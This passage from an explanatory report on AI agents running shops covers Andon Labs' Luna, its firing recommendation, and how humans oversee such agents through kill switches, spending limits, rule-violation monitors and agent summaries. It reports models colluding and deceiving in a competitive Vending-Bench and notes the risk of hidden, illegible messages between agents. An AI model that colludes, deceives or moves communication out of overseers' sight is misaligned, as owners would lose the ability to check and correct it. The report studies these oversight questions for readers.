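Luna was officially the manager, but a person steered it towards the decision, which is the reverse of the situation with Sotala's infallible adviser. Andon Labs later replayed the case with seven leading models and said that most would have made the same decision. If the replay included the leading question, it may mainly show that the models agree with their bosses. A better test would give each model only the attendance records and the policy.

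Luna was also far more lenient than Amazon's time-tracking system. In another incident in July, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Petersson doubts that this leniency will last, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. Carson called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. But he described working for an AI as "nauseating" and said he was there because he needed the work, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*.

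### Taking Luna out

Andon Labs can cancel Luna's credit card or change its passwords at any time. It has also changed the model that runs Luna. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal, and Claude Fable 5 during the other July incident. The shop stayed open through these changes, so Andon does not seem to depend on any one model.

The shop could probably do without an AI manager. Carson told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. The baristas in Stockholm publicly mock Mona's purchases. These workers can disobey with little risk partly because Andon employs them, not the agent. Someone whose next errand depends on an agent's review might be more careful about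 disobeying.

People check only some of Luna's decisions. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input, and says that Luna asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon's staff when Luna breaks a rule. Limited checking seems reasonable for a small shop, since reviewing an order for a few candles may cost more than the mistakes it would prevent.

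In 2025 a person had to approve each of Claudius's purchases. Andon and its partners dropped that check for Luna, which received a credit card. Luna's $100,000 budget limits the possible losses. A larger company that gave an agent access to its main bank account would need a spending limit that the agent could not change.

Pion could also make AI agents harder to remove. Its users can intervene at any level, but they can also set a general direction and leave the agents to work. After a few years, the agents might have information that nobody on the staff has, such as which suppliers are reliable and what the company has promised its customers. The owner could check whether the staff can still run the company manually by going without the agents for a week each year and seeing whether orders go missing.

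### What the owner can read

During the first phase of Project Vend, people could read everything Claudius wrote, but Claudius did not know that its wholesaler and the people filling its fridge worked for the same company. Some researchers worry about the reverse, in which agents can read more and more about people but become harder for them to follow.

Pion's design makes this possible on a small scale. An agent called Andonos supervises the other agents and reports to the user, who does not have to deal with them directly. This saves time, but an owner who relies on Andonos knows the business only through an AI's summary. A summary of 10,000 emails between agents is much harder to check than a summary of the stock, which a shopkeeper can confirm by counting the candles.

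In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list several possible failures, including communication between agents that "drifts beyond human legibility", hidden messages, and oversight that cannot keep up. A company that runs every agent in a system can require them all to write in plain English and keep logs. If other companies run some of the agents, it cannot impose this on them, and on the open internet it may not know whose agents they are.

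There is little evidence of such drift at Andon's businesses. Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes messaged each other all night and ended up writing about "eternal transcendence" in capital letters. These messages didn't help sell snacks, but anyone could read them, and Anthropic eventually solved the problem with firmer instructions. In a version of Vending-Bench in which agents compete, Andon found that models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards colluded and deceived. Anthropic took this into account when training Opus 4.8, which deceived less.

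People can also miss what matters even when they can read every message. In April 2026 Anthropic let Claude buy and sell second-hand goods on behalf of 69 employees, and the agents made 186 deals worth about $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and found that some agents performed much better than others. The participants could not tell, since they could see the prices they got but not what a better agent would have got for them.

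Some publishers now also write for agents. The code of one version of Perrigo's article labels it as a page for agents. Below the headline, a sponsored section labelled as an advertisement for agents presents facts about a professional association in tables and answered questions. A person who found the page could read it easily. But if an agent repeats those facts without naming the sponsor, the person who asked will not know that they came from an advertisement.

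Outsiders can see even less of how agents run businesses. In *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, Zinner (2026) searched for operations in which an agent has a continuing job, makes decisions with consequences and leaves a detailed public record, and found only a handful. The search was not systematic, because Zinner publishes a newsletter with an AI and was looking for similar projects. Companies also often keep unpublished records. Journalists could work out who had steered the firing at Andon Market because Andon Labs kept its conversations with Luna and shared them with *TIME*.
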